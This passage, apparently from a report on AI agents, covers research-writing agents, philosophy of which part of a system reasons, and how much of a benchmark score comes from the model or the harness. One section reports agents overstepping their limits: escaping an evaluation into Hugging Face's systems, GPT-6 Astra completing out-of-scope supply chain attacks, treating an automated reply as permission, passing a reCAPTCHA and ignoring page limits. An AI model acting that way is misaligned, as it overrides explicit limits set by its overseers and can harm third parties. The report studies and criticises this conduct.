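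When the question about tables was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the results were similar, though Sol found more realistic data. This makes it less likely that one model or one harness caused the failures. Still, there were only two questions, and the graders were co-authors of the evaluation who knew that an AI had written the papers. The bug in the first harness reset the agents' sessions 19 times in all, and the agents lost context each time. The agents were also required to produce a paper, so they could not just report that they had no good answer. No human researcher attempted the questions in six days for comparison, and the original authors had spent months on them. The papers scored well below the standard of a leading conference, but a person with the same deadline might have fallen short too.

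Newer models may do better when a task has a definite goal. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that in simulated security tests two Astra models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and combined what they learned. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours. An agent in those tests can tell whether an attempt has worked, whereas Opus had no equally clear way to tell whether its experiments were good enough to settle a research question.

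### Staying within the task

The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study also broke explicit rules. They acknowledged instructions about how long to explore before writing, then ignored them, and both final papers exceeded the page limit. The researchers attribute this partly to compaction, which can remove instructions or make them less clear over a long run, so the model may not be the only cause.

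An agent that exceeds its authority in a security test can do far more harm than one that writes an overlong paper. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that AI agents had broken into its systems, and OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its security evaluations. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model that faces a very hard or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the results.

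AISI published its own test of Astra on 28 September 2026. It put the model in a simulated security exercise and recorded whether it attacked software outside the permitted scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the figures, which put the two models in the opposite order:

| | OpenAI's test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | A very hard or impossible security task | A simulated exercise with software outside its scope |
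| What the figures count | Going beyond the authorised target | Completing an attack on out-of-scope software |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.2% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0% | 29.2% |

Both sets of figures can be correct, because the tests measure different things. OpenAI's test covers one kind of temptation, modelled on an incident OpenAI already knew about. AISI's simulation gave the agent more ways to exceed its task. AISI's figure also depends on skill, because an attack counts only if the model completes it, so Sol may have scored lower partly because it was less capable. But skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since AISI found that Astra carried out various unauthorised activities at a higher rate than Sol.

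The results also have different limits. OpenAI warns in the September revision of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Even in the same setting, a model that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks, but it considers its main limitation to be that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation. If it did, it might have taken more risks because nothing real was at stake, or fewer because it expected someone to be watching, so the true rate could be lower or higher.

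Unclear instructions explain only part of the behaviour. AISI rewrote its instructions to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, and Astra still occasionally completed an attack outside them. In a separate AISI evaluation in July, the prompt named several systems as out of scope. OpenAI says AISI identified 19 cases in which agents went beyond the scope, two involving Sol and 17 involving a model from another company. Without knowing the number of runs, we cannot tell which model was more likely to do this.

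Serious lapses seem to be much rarer in ordinary work. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software security company Socket, describes a simulation of 54,218 tasks that produced 34 serious warnings about Astra, or about one per 1,600 tasks, and 73 about Sol. These results support OpenAI's view that Astra generally behaves better than Sol, although warnings about searching for passwords and similar credentials were more frequent for Astra.

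According to Help Net Security, AISI found that Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, while Sol never asked. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking was a good sign, because it suggests Astra recognised that the decision might not be its to make. But a vague automatic message does not cancel an explicit limit, and a careful employee would have waited for a person to answer.

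The harness contributed to this failure, as it did when Astra received a standard message to continue and went on to pass the reCAPTCHA. The shop's agent could run into the same problem if the shop replaced the supervisor who approves refunds above €100 with an automatic reply and let the agent decide what the reply meant. The limit would then depend on the model's restraint.

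## Whether the reasoning belongs to the model or to the whole system

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which Searle cannot read. He matches the symbols by shape and passes back the ones the rule book lists as a reply. The replies are as good as a native speaker's, but Searle doesn't understand a word. A computer following the same rules would have nothing he lacks, so he concludes that running a program is never enough to give a machine intentionality, the property of being about something. He argues that a machine could have intentionality only if it had causal powers equal to the brain's.

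According to the systems reply, Searle is only the processor in the room, and any understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rule book and symbols. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book, do every step in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. In a passage reprinted in The New York Review of Books, he also ridicules the idea that a person who doesn't understand Chinese could form a system that does when combined with "bits of paper".

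That phrase makes the room sound much smaller than it would have to be. A language model with 70 billion weights needs roughly 140 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token. At one operation per second, Searle would need about 4,400 years for each token. Nobody has a reliable intuition about whether a process of that size could understand anything, but its size isn't evidence that it can.

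In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), John McCarthy found a more specific problem with Searle's answer, which assumed that any understanding produced in Searle's head would have to be his own. McCarthy calls the man Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out Dr. Jekyll. Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but Jekyll might, if the process meets certain other conditions for understanding. Computers give a reason to doubt Searle's assumption, since one machine can simulate another and the two can hold quite different information. McCarthy's reply blocks Searle's conclusion but doesn't show that the room understands, because it leaves the other conditions open.

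Searle's argument is also about understanding rather than reasoning. Reasoning, as this report uses the word, requires only that a conclusion depend on intermediate steps, and the steps in the Chinese room could meet that condition even if nobody understood them.

### Two cases and six candidates

Suppose the customer with the cracked coffee machine decides to keep it, and the shop's policy gives her 35% of the price back. The model writes a tool call, 0.35 × 180. A calculator returns 63, and the model offers her €63.

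Suppose instead that she wants the full refund and the company supplying the model has an outage after step 2. The harness has saved notes about the order and the contact log. It passes them to another company's model, which reads them and requests the refund.

At least six things could be what reasoned or judged in these cases:

- **The trained model:** the network's weights, which are the same for every customer.
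- **A running copy:** the weights loaded on particular hardware.
- **The conversation:** the series of runs that share one history.
- **The character:** the helpful assistant that the customer seems to be talking to.
- **The agent:** the model in its harness, with its tools and notes.
- **The deployed system:** the agent together with the shop's data, rules and supervisor.

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) call the choice among such candidates the individuation problem. They point out that even people who regard a model's beliefs as a useful fiction face this problem, because they still have to say whose beliefs the fiction is about.

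The philosopher David Chalmers argues that the thing we talk to is not the trained model. As Beckmann and Butlin summarise his reasons, a model is an abstract function, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs fits it. He also rejects a running copy of the model, because one message may go to a server in New York and the next to one in Texas, and each server handles many conversations at once.

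These are good reasons not to treat the trained model as a conversation partner, but weaker reasons to deny that it has abilities. A chess player still has the ability to play chess while she is asleep. Similarly, a model's weights can give every copy the ability to weigh a customer's evidence. But the weighing on 12 April took place in a particular run of the model, on the context given to that run.

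### The model inside the system

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, asks us to distinguish the "bare-bones" model from the system that contains it. His example is a chatbot that correctly answers that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The bare model only predicts which words are likely to follow the question. He thinks saying that it knows the answer is a category mistake, much like saying that an encyclopedia does. He thinks saying this of the whole chatbot at least makes sense, but is still false for a simple chatbot because it cannot check its words against the world.

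In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan explains that he was making a point about when the word "belief" is appropriate, not about what a belief ultimately is. The word is normally used for creatures that can go and find things out, as a person does by walking over to a pot to see whether it is full. A simple chatbot can't do this, but the word needs fewer caveats as developers add images, web searches, the ability to run code and eventually a body.

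The refund agent is partway up this scale because it searched the contact log and acted on what it found, which is a little like looking into the pot. A calculator should count for less, because it makes the agent more accurate without giving it any new information about the customer. Shanahan's distinction suggests that the agent's beliefs can survive the change of supplier. If they belong to the system, they needn't end when one of its parts changes.

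Shanahan treats reasoning separately, because logic doesn't depend on subject matter. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever those words mean. So a model's isolation from the world is no reason to deny that it can reason. But he worries that it may only imitate arguments from its training text. One remedy he suggests is to put the model inside an algorithm whose steps follow the rules of logic. The system's reasoning would then be trustworthy, but much of that would be due to the algorithm rather than the model.

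He goes too far when he says that the model's internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth, since Othello-GPT's internal states tracked the board. But tracking a board from a list of moves is different from looking at one, so his argument for considering the wider system still holds.

### The conversation as a thread

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes our conversation partners as "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour makes sense on the assumption that it has the belief, whether or not it really does. Even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat meets this standard. Quasi-beliefs are therefore useful for describing a model's behaviour, but attributing them to a model doesn't establish whether it judges.

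Chalmers identifies the quasi-agent with a thread, meaning a series of runs that each receive the conversation so far from the one before. He compares it to the television series *Severance*, in which some people have separate memories for work and home. The thread continues after a move to another server, or even a change of model, as long as the conversation is passed on. In the outage, the replacement gets only notes, so whether the thread continues depends on how much of the conversation they preserve. His account is vague about how much is enough.

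Beckmann and Butlin think that changing the model results in a new mind. As a model reads and writes, it stores the results of its internal calculations for each token and uses them when processing later ones. In Llama 3 70B, a prediction made after 100 tokens draws on 64,000 of these links to earlier positions. The links can carry something like a plan. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and found that Claude had represented the word "rabbit" before it began writing the line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

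If another model took over after "His hunger", it would get the words but not the stored calculations. It would have to reread the text and do its own calculations, which might lead to a different rhyme, as in "His hunger grew into a lifelong habit." Moving the same model to another server is less disruptive, because it can reread the text and reconstruct nearly the same internal states.

This argument runs into trouble with agents that run for hours, because the reconstruction works only if the text is the same. When a harness compacts a long history, the model reads a summary instead, and its plans may be lost even though the weights haven't changed. By Beckmann and Butlin's standard, compaction could interrupt a mind almost as badly as an outage. If their view is applied strictly, one long coding job could be the work of many short-lived minds, so the view is a poor guide to who did the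 job.

### Minds in characters

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, attribute the mind to the chatbot's character. They start from a form of interpretationism in which something has a mind if attributing mental states to it is the most efficient way to predict its behaviour. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man called Chuck talks to Wilson, a volleyball with a painted face. Knowing Wilson's supposed wishes doesn't help anyone predict what the ball will do. A chatbot's character replies, so two users can test the same guess about it and correct their expectations in the same way.

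If we counted a mind wherever assuming one helps predict behavior, we would count too many. When two friends play Dungeons & Dragons, a queen's love of order helps predict her next line, but so do the beliefs and intentions of the friend playing her. The friends' minds explain the game just as well without separate minds for their characters, so Keeling and Street don't count the queen as a mind. They do count the chatbot's character as one, because they find no coherent mind behind it that could be playing the part. Several models may contribute to one character, and outside the chat format trained models can behave in ways that make little psychological sense.

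Jonathan Birch disagrees with Keeling and Street and holds that the persisting chatbot is an illusion. He compares it to a clinic where patients see a different doctor each time and only the notes carry over. Keeling and Street reply that two copies of the same model, unlike two doctors, have identical dispositions. They also argue that a character can survive a change to a different model, as long as the new model can play the same character. In *The Princess Bride*, for example, several men in turn are the Dread Pirate Roberts. On this view, the shop's patient, careful assistant would survive the outage if the replacement model were also patient and careful, but if the replacement were harsh, the assistant might be a new character.

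They acknowledge that the argument is only as strong as interpretationism. It also fits the refund case poorly. They hold that characters emerge as the user and the model each form expectations about the other, but this customer writes one message, and most of the work is database searches. It is reasonable to say that the customer was dealing with the character, but this is less helpful for identifying what weighed the dented carton against her signature.

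There is also evidence that characters depend on states inside the network. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious, and edited only the model's stored calculations for its earlier replies. They asked it ten times who it was. It always called itself a "ghost in the machine" before the edit and a "language model" afterwards. The visible conversation was the same, so the words alone did not determine the character. This was a small, preliminary experiment on one model.

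Beckmann and Butlin therefore take two other views seriously. On the first, a conversation contains a new mind whenever the model settles into a different character. On the second, a mind is the machinery in one model that produces a given character, in every conversation where that character appears. On both views, the replacement in the outage would be a new mind, however well it imitated the old one.

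### Notebooks and calculators

Chalmers had earlier helped to develop the theory that minds can extend beyond the brain. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes the information he needs in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. Someone with a good memory would have believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before recalling the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook does the job of memory. He always carries it, consults it easily and trusts what is written in it.

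They make the same argument about processes. A step that we would call thinking if it happened in someone's head should also count as thinking when it happens outside the head. A clerk who works out 35% of €180 in her head is reasoning, so the calculator's step would also be part of the agent's reasoning, at least if the agent always has the calculator and relies on it.

Critics object that this counts too much as part of the mind. A phone is always at hand too, and many people trust what they find on it, so they would seem to have believed much of what's on the web before they looked it up. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue that connecting something to a thinking process doesn't make it part of that process. The conditions about access and trust exclude some cases, such as the courier's note, which the refund agent read once, but they don't give a sharp boundary.

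The objection is weaker for agents than for people, because a person without her notebook still remembers most of her day, while a model retains nothing about its task between calls. If everything outside the network were only a tool, a model working on a ten-hour job would start from nothing at each step. When reasoning spans many steps, the whole agent is therefore a natural candidate for what is doing it.

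The outage reverses Otto's situation, since the notebook remains and Otto is gone. A stranger who found and trusted the notebook might come to share Otto's belief about the museum, but he would not become Otto. The theory can count notes as part of a mind without implying that the notes alone keep that mind existing.

### Where the verdicts differ

These philosophers do not discuss the refund, so the table applies their views to it.

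| View | The calculator returns 63 | A new model takes over with the old notes |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | Nothing in the system understands the sum | There was no mind before or after |
| Shanahan | The calculator belongs to the wider system | The system probably continues |
| Chalmers's thread | The result enters the thread's memory | Same quasi-agent, if enough of the conversation carries over |
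| Beckmann and Butlin's case for one mind per model | The model's run uses the result | A new mind |
| Keeling and Street | The character offers €63 | Same character, if the new model can keep it up |
| Clark and Chalmers | Part of the reasoning, if always available and trusted | Notes can carry beliefs over, but may not preserve the believer |

The views differ only about boundaries in the calculator case, since everyone can accept that the model chose the sum, the calculator worked it out and the offer depended on both. They differ more deeply about the change of model because it separates memory from whatever uses it. In people the two normally stay together, so our ordinary words for minds have no settled use when they are separated.

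What the notes contained matters more to the customer than how many minds were involved. Suppose they read "One chat, opened 7 March. No employee joined. No text saved." The new model then had to decide for itself whether that was a report. If they read "Customer reported the damage in time", the first model had already judged the case and the second only acted on the result. The saved notes would show which happened, without anyone having to settle the number of minds.

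### Replacing one part at a time

Engineers might prefer a practical test that assigns a capacity to the part whose replacement removes it. This works well for the calculator. If a faulty calculator returned 36, the model would still have chosen the right calculation, so exact arithmetic belongs to the calculator. Choosing the calculation belongs to the model, because if a weaker model entered 0.35 + 180, the calculator would correctly add the numbers even though it was the wrong calculation.

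The test fails when a capacity needs both parts. Recall the two changes that could have cost the customer her refund, a poorer search tool and a model that treats the deadline as final:

| | Search finds the chat of 7 March | Search finds only chats with saved text |
|---|---|---|
| Model that checks the log | Refund | Refusal |
| Model that treats the deadline as final | Refusal | Refusal |

In the refund case, replacing either the model or the search tool removes the correct decision, so by the test the capacity belongs entirely to the model and also entirely to the tool. Backups cause the opposite problem. If two models checked the log independently and either could trigger the refund, replacing either one alone would change nothing, so the capacity would belong to neither.

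The result also depends on what the engineer puts in a part's place. For example, switching to the ReAct harness stopped GPT-OSS from building catalyst surfaces but made no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test finds parts that a result needs, including some that do no reasoning. A power supply would pass the test for every capacity the system has, since nothing works without it.

Describing a capacity more narrowly makes it easier to tell whether it belongs to the model or to the whole system. Deciding a refund correctly requires both the search tool and the model, but weighing a contact log that is already in the context can belong to the model, because an engineer can keep the context fixed and change only the model. This comparison isn't perfectly neutral, since a model may handle one format better than another, but it distinguishes a model that ignored the chat from one that never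 received it. Deciding how much of a score to credit to each part is a separate question that requires measurements.

### Capacity and responsibility

Knowing which part of the system weighed the evidence helps to explain a decision and prevent the next mistake, but it doesn't show who should answer for the decision. A ten-year-old can reason well but isn't liable for a contract, and a shop is liable for a faulty till even though the till doesn't reason.

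In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's mistake without having to decide whether the chatbot had understood the passenger's question. The chatbot had wrongly told the passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after he travelled. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay.

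The same would apply to the coffee machine. If the shop wrongly refuses the refund, it owes the customer €180 whether the thread, the character or nothing survived the outage. The supervisor may also be at fault for approving requests without reading them, and the shop may have a complaint against whoever built its search tool. Several people can each be fully responsible for one mistake, so the double counting that spoils the replacement test is normal when assigning responsibility. In some cases the law lets an injured person recover the whole sum from any one of the people who caused the harm.

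Beckmann and Butlin mention that we may one day want to hold AI systems themselves responsible. It would then matter in practice which candidate we held responsible. A single conversation might have ended before the customer complained, and it would have no money to repay her. A company still exists the following week, and it can repay her and change the search tool before the next customer writes.

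## How much of a result comes from the model and how much from the harness

The customer got her refund only when a model that checks the contact log had a search tool that could find her chat. Replacing one part at a time therefore made each part look entirely responsible. A crossed experiment tests every combination by running every model in every harness on the same tasks. If a refund counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the four combinations of model and search tool score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The standard way of dividing up the variation in such scores attributes a third to the model, a third to the search tool and a third to the combination. In real experiments the split has been much less even, and the results differ on which part matters more.

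### Splitting a grid of scores

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that for long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. In May 2026 they published an experiment with GLM-5.1 from Z.ai, GPT-5.4 from OpenAI and Kimi K2.6 from Moonshot AI. Each model tried 100 tasks twice in each of three harnesses. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source Python software.

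The minimal harness keeps adding to the history, passes on raw error messages and never retries a failed tool call. The improved harness summarises old steps, retrieves those that seem relevant, offers fewer tools and retries failed tool calls. The full harness does all this and also checks the model's work at each step, watches for repeated actions and can return to an earlier state. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the two runs.

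| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Harness's average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

To split the variation, we write each score as a sum of four terms:

$$B_{mh} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is how far the model's average lies from it, and $\beta_h$ is how far the harness's average lies from it. The sum of these three terms is the predicted score for a pairing, and the interaction, $\gamma_{mh}$, is the actual score minus the predicted one. For GLM-5.1 in the full harness, the predicted score is 58.11 + 0.06 + 5.06, or about 63.2. The actual score was 65.5, so the interaction is +2.3. For Kimi K2.6 in the same harness, the interaction is −1.7.

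Squaring the terms of each kind and adding them up over the nine cells gives the shares:

| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 5.06 | 3% |
| Harness | 150.06 | 88% |
| Interaction | 16.28 | 9% |

Zhang and colleagues report a different figure, a ratio of 7.8 between harness variance and model variance. They take each model's three scores, calculate how much these vary across harnesses, and average the results. Then they do the same for each harness's three scores across models. But GLM-5.1's scores vary partly because the full harness is better for every model and partly because it suits GLM-5.1 especially well. Both averages therefore include the interaction:

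$$\frac{150.06 + 16.28}{5.06 + 16.28} \approx 7.8$$

Without the interaction, the ratio would be about 30. The 7.8 compares the effect of changing the harness around a given model with the effect of changing the model inside a given harness, while the 30 compares averages across the whole grid. The paper labels both quantities "MV", for model variance, so they are easy to confuse. Neither ratio measures how much of the work the harness did.

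### Which of these differences could be chance

Moving from the minimal to the full harness raised GLM-5.1's score by 13 points and the others' by 8.5, and the gain appeared in both runs. Chance is unlikely to explain all of that. The agents' records suggest two reasons for the gain. In the minimal harness, agents often found a plausible fix but ran out of steps or lost track of what they had learned. The full harness also caught many patches that repaired the reported fault but broke something else.

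The differences between models are much smaller, between 0.5 and 5 points. Suppose two equally good models get different results on 20 of the 100 tasks. Which model succeeds on each of those 20 is like a coin toss, so the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5 points. No gap between models in the grid is much larger than that.

The rankings are even weaker evidence. GPT-5.4 came first in the minimal harness, Kimi K2.6 in the improved one and GLM-5.1 in the full one. Zhang and colleagues compare each pair of models across each pair of harnesses, find that the order reverses in six of nine comparisons, and treat this as a sign of interaction between model and harness. Six is the most reversals possible with three models and three harnesses, but it is also roughly what we would expect if the models were equally good. If they finished in random order in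 every harness, there would be 4.5 reversals on average, and all six would occur about 47% of the time.

### Harnesses that people already use

Few companies would choose a harness as bare as the minimal one. In February 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, made a more realistic comparison. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Sceptics had suggested that METR's results were too low because it used its own harnesses instead of Claude Code or Codex, whose makers have tuned them for their own models.

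One of METR's harnesses, ReAct, is a simple loop. The other, Triframe, calls the model several times before each action to get advice, propose actions and rate the proposals, then carries out the highest-rated one. METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex. It then resampled the results many times to see how often each product came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

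METR checked whether Claude Code had run short of tokens, but quadrupling the budget to 32 million barely changed the result. A more plausible explanation is that people normally use these products interactively, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. Opus in Claude Code once found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, but still submitted it.

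This result makes it unlikely that the tuned products greatly outperform METR's own harnesses, at least for those two models. It doesn't show that the harnesses are equally good, because a test can miss a real difference. METR also saw preliminary signs that Opus did better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 did the reverse. If those signs are right, which harness worked better depended on the model, even among METR's own harnesses.

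#### Changing the harness and running it again

The same agent can get different results from one run to the next, so a difference between two harnesses means little unless it is compared with the difference between repeated runs. Liu and Han added this control in *What Does a Harness Buy?* (October 2026). They ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. They ran some combinations of model and harness once and others two or three times.

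On the 45 hardest tasks, each harness came first with two of the models, and two harnesses tied on the seventh. Averaged over all seven models, the harnesses were at most 1.5 points apart. Liu and Han also counted the tasks that changed from success to failure, or the reverse, between two runs:

| What changed between the runs | Tasks with a different outcome (median) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
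| The harness | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

They also checked whether any harness reliably solved tasks that the others didn't, using two runs of each harness with the two Qwen models. In 12 cases, exactly one of two harnesses solved a task in each run. It was the same harness both times in 5 of those cases and a different one in the other 7. When they compared the two models in the same way, it was the same model both times in 10 of 15 cases.

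By this standard, the two runs in Zhang and colleagues' grid were unusually alike, differing by at most one point in any cell. Liu and Han cite a study in which ten runs of one unchanged agent on all 500 tasks differed by up to 6 points. In their own data for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the other 445 tasks, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent fell 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. The difference was not significant when both runs were combined, so someone who had made only the second run could have reported a harness effect.

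Some effects were large. With Qwen3.8-27B on the 445 tasks, OpenCode solved 8 to 9 points fewer than the other two harnesses. The model's long answers often hit a length limit. Claude Code then prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. This ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts, 33 of which failed. Raising the limit seemed to help, but the improvement was not statistically significant. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points in two runs. OpenCode's average across models therefore obscures large differences in opposite directions.

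The harness had a clearer effect on cost. For GLM-5.3-Flash on the hardest tasks, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest. Claude Code cost 4.28 yuan per solved task and OpenCode cost 1.36, though their success rates were too close to tell apart. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But mini-SWE-agent never shortens its history, and with DeepSeek-V4-Flash it took so many steps that it used more tokens than any other harness.

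### Why the shares disagree

The same breakdown gives very different shares for the pass rates that Liu and Han report on the 45 hardest tasks. The model accounts for about 96% of the variation, the harness for 0.2%, and interaction and chance together for the remaining 4%.

Both results follow largely from what the researchers chose to compare. Zhang and colleagues picked three models that scored almost the same on a coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6 points) and designed three harnesses to differ as much as possible in how they manage an agent. With so little variation among the models, the harness was almost certain to get the larger share. Liu and Han tested three mature harnesses with models ranging from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which solved about 12 of the 45 tasks, to Claude Opus 5.5, which solved about 37.

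We can see how much this matters by replacing Kimi K2.6 in the first grid with an invented older model that scores 25, 28.5 and 33.5, which is 30 points below GPT-5.4 in every harness. The full harness still beats the minimal one by 10 points on average, but the harness's share falls sharply.

| Grid | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| The same grid with the invented older model | 92% | 8% | Under 1% |
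| Liu and Han, seven models | 96% | 0.2% | 4% |
| Liu and Han, without the strongest and weakest model | 67% | 4% | 29% |

The last row shows that the choice of models is only part of the explanation. Even among five models of moderate strength, the harness's own share stays small because no harness is better on average. Most of the remaining variation comes from differences between pairings of model and harness, and some of those differences are due to chance.

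Biologists face the same problem with heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that genetic differences account for. In a town where everyone eats well, genes account for most of the differences in height. If half the children go hungry, diet accounts for a much larger share, even though their genes are the same. Heritability doesn't measure how many centimetres of one child's height came from her genes. In the same way, 88% and 0.2% don't measure how much of one repaired program the harness contributed.

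The same caution applies to the shares of 41.4% for reasoning ability and 1.5% for the harness that Ríos-García and colleagues found in their laboratory tasks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that harness variance depends on which harnesses researchers sample, and they limit their claim to comparable leading models on long tasks. The claim is plausible within those limits, but it is close to saying that when models hardly differ, something else must explain the differences in score.

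The range of scores also depends on which models and harnesses are compared. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repair tasks, six leading models in one standard harness scored within 4.9 points of each other, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in the standard harness. Liu and Han report that on the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with one model and 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness. A group of twelve models is also more likely than a group of five harnesses to include an unusually good or bad one.

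### What very large gaps contain

Changing the harness has sometimes moved a score by far more than 10 points. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, published in June, Starace (2026) tested five models on 139 questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. He announced his hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards. One harness was ReAct. In another, a planner divides the task, an actor carries out the parts and a rater reviews progress. In the third, the model writes a plan without tools, then follows it in a new run.

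The headline result is that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% on the harder questions in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. This 28-point gap leaves out runs that failed because Anthropic's service returned an error code the software could not read, a fault that mostly affected the two more structured harnesses. If the failed runs count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points.

| Model | Best minus worst harness, all runs | Without runs affected by the fault |
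|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

Counting a fault in the service as the agent's mistake is clearly unfair, but leaving those runs out may be too generous. The fault occurred when an agent fetched a web page, so questions that need many pages would have triggered it more often, and those may also be the harder questions. Chance alone would also produce some gap between the best and worst of three harnesses, because that difference can never be negative. GPT-5.5's 6-point gap could be mostly due to chance.

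ReAct also had different tools from the other harnesses, which affects every comparison with it. It had a web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor, so the 28-point difference reflects the tools as well as how the harness organised the work. The two structured harnesses had identical tools, which makes the difference between them much easier to interpret. With Gemini, which the fault didn't affect, they scored 75.2% and 86.0% on the harder questions, a difference of about 11 points.

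The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests agents on nine benchmarks, found even larger gaps. According to Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a small set of repair tasks in SWE-agent and 34% in the leaderboard's own generalist harness. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini dropped by nearly 48 points. SWE-agent's advantage is unsurprising, because it gives a model commands designed for finding and editing code, while a generalist harness has to serve all kinds of tasks.

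Some gaps reflect how well researchers connected a harness to a benchmark. Liu and Han describe a study in which the same model and harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter (the software that links the harness to the tests) and 73.4% with a complete one. In *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran one model in nine harnesses on 23 benchmarks, and average correctness ranged from about 0.42 to 0.77. They call the differences in accuracy limited, although 0.35 is a wide range. Part of it could come from the connections, which they standardised for all nine harnesses.

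These results are compatible with Liu and Han's. A harness that fails to provide a tool, breaks a connection or cuts off an answer can reduce a model's score by a large fraction. When harnesses avoid such failures, the remaining differences between them are usually small and depend on the model.

### Separate scores for models and harnesses

A crossed experiment is expensive, because every new model has to run in every harness. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, estimate the two contributions from results that already exist. Public leaderboards rarely include the same agent twice, but the same model often appears in several harnesses and the same harness with several models. In April 2026 they published a version of item response theory, the method from educational testing, that gives each model an ability $\theta_m$, each harness an ability $\theta_h$ and each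 task a difficulty $b$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m + \theta_h - b)}}$$

The model's and the harness's abilities are added together, so a good harness helps every model by the same amount on this scale, but not by the same number of percentage points. The estimated abilities are 2.607 for Claude Opus 4.5, −2.714 for GPT-4o, −0.713 for Claude Code and 0.769 for ForgeCode, another coding harness. On a task of difficulty 2, moving from Claude Code to ForgeCode would raise Opus's predicted chance of success from 47% to 80%, but GPT-4o's only from 0.4% to 1.9%. Some of the apparent interaction between model and harness in a table of percentages may therefore come from the percentage scale, because changing the harness has little effect on the percentage when a model is nearly certain to fail or succeed.

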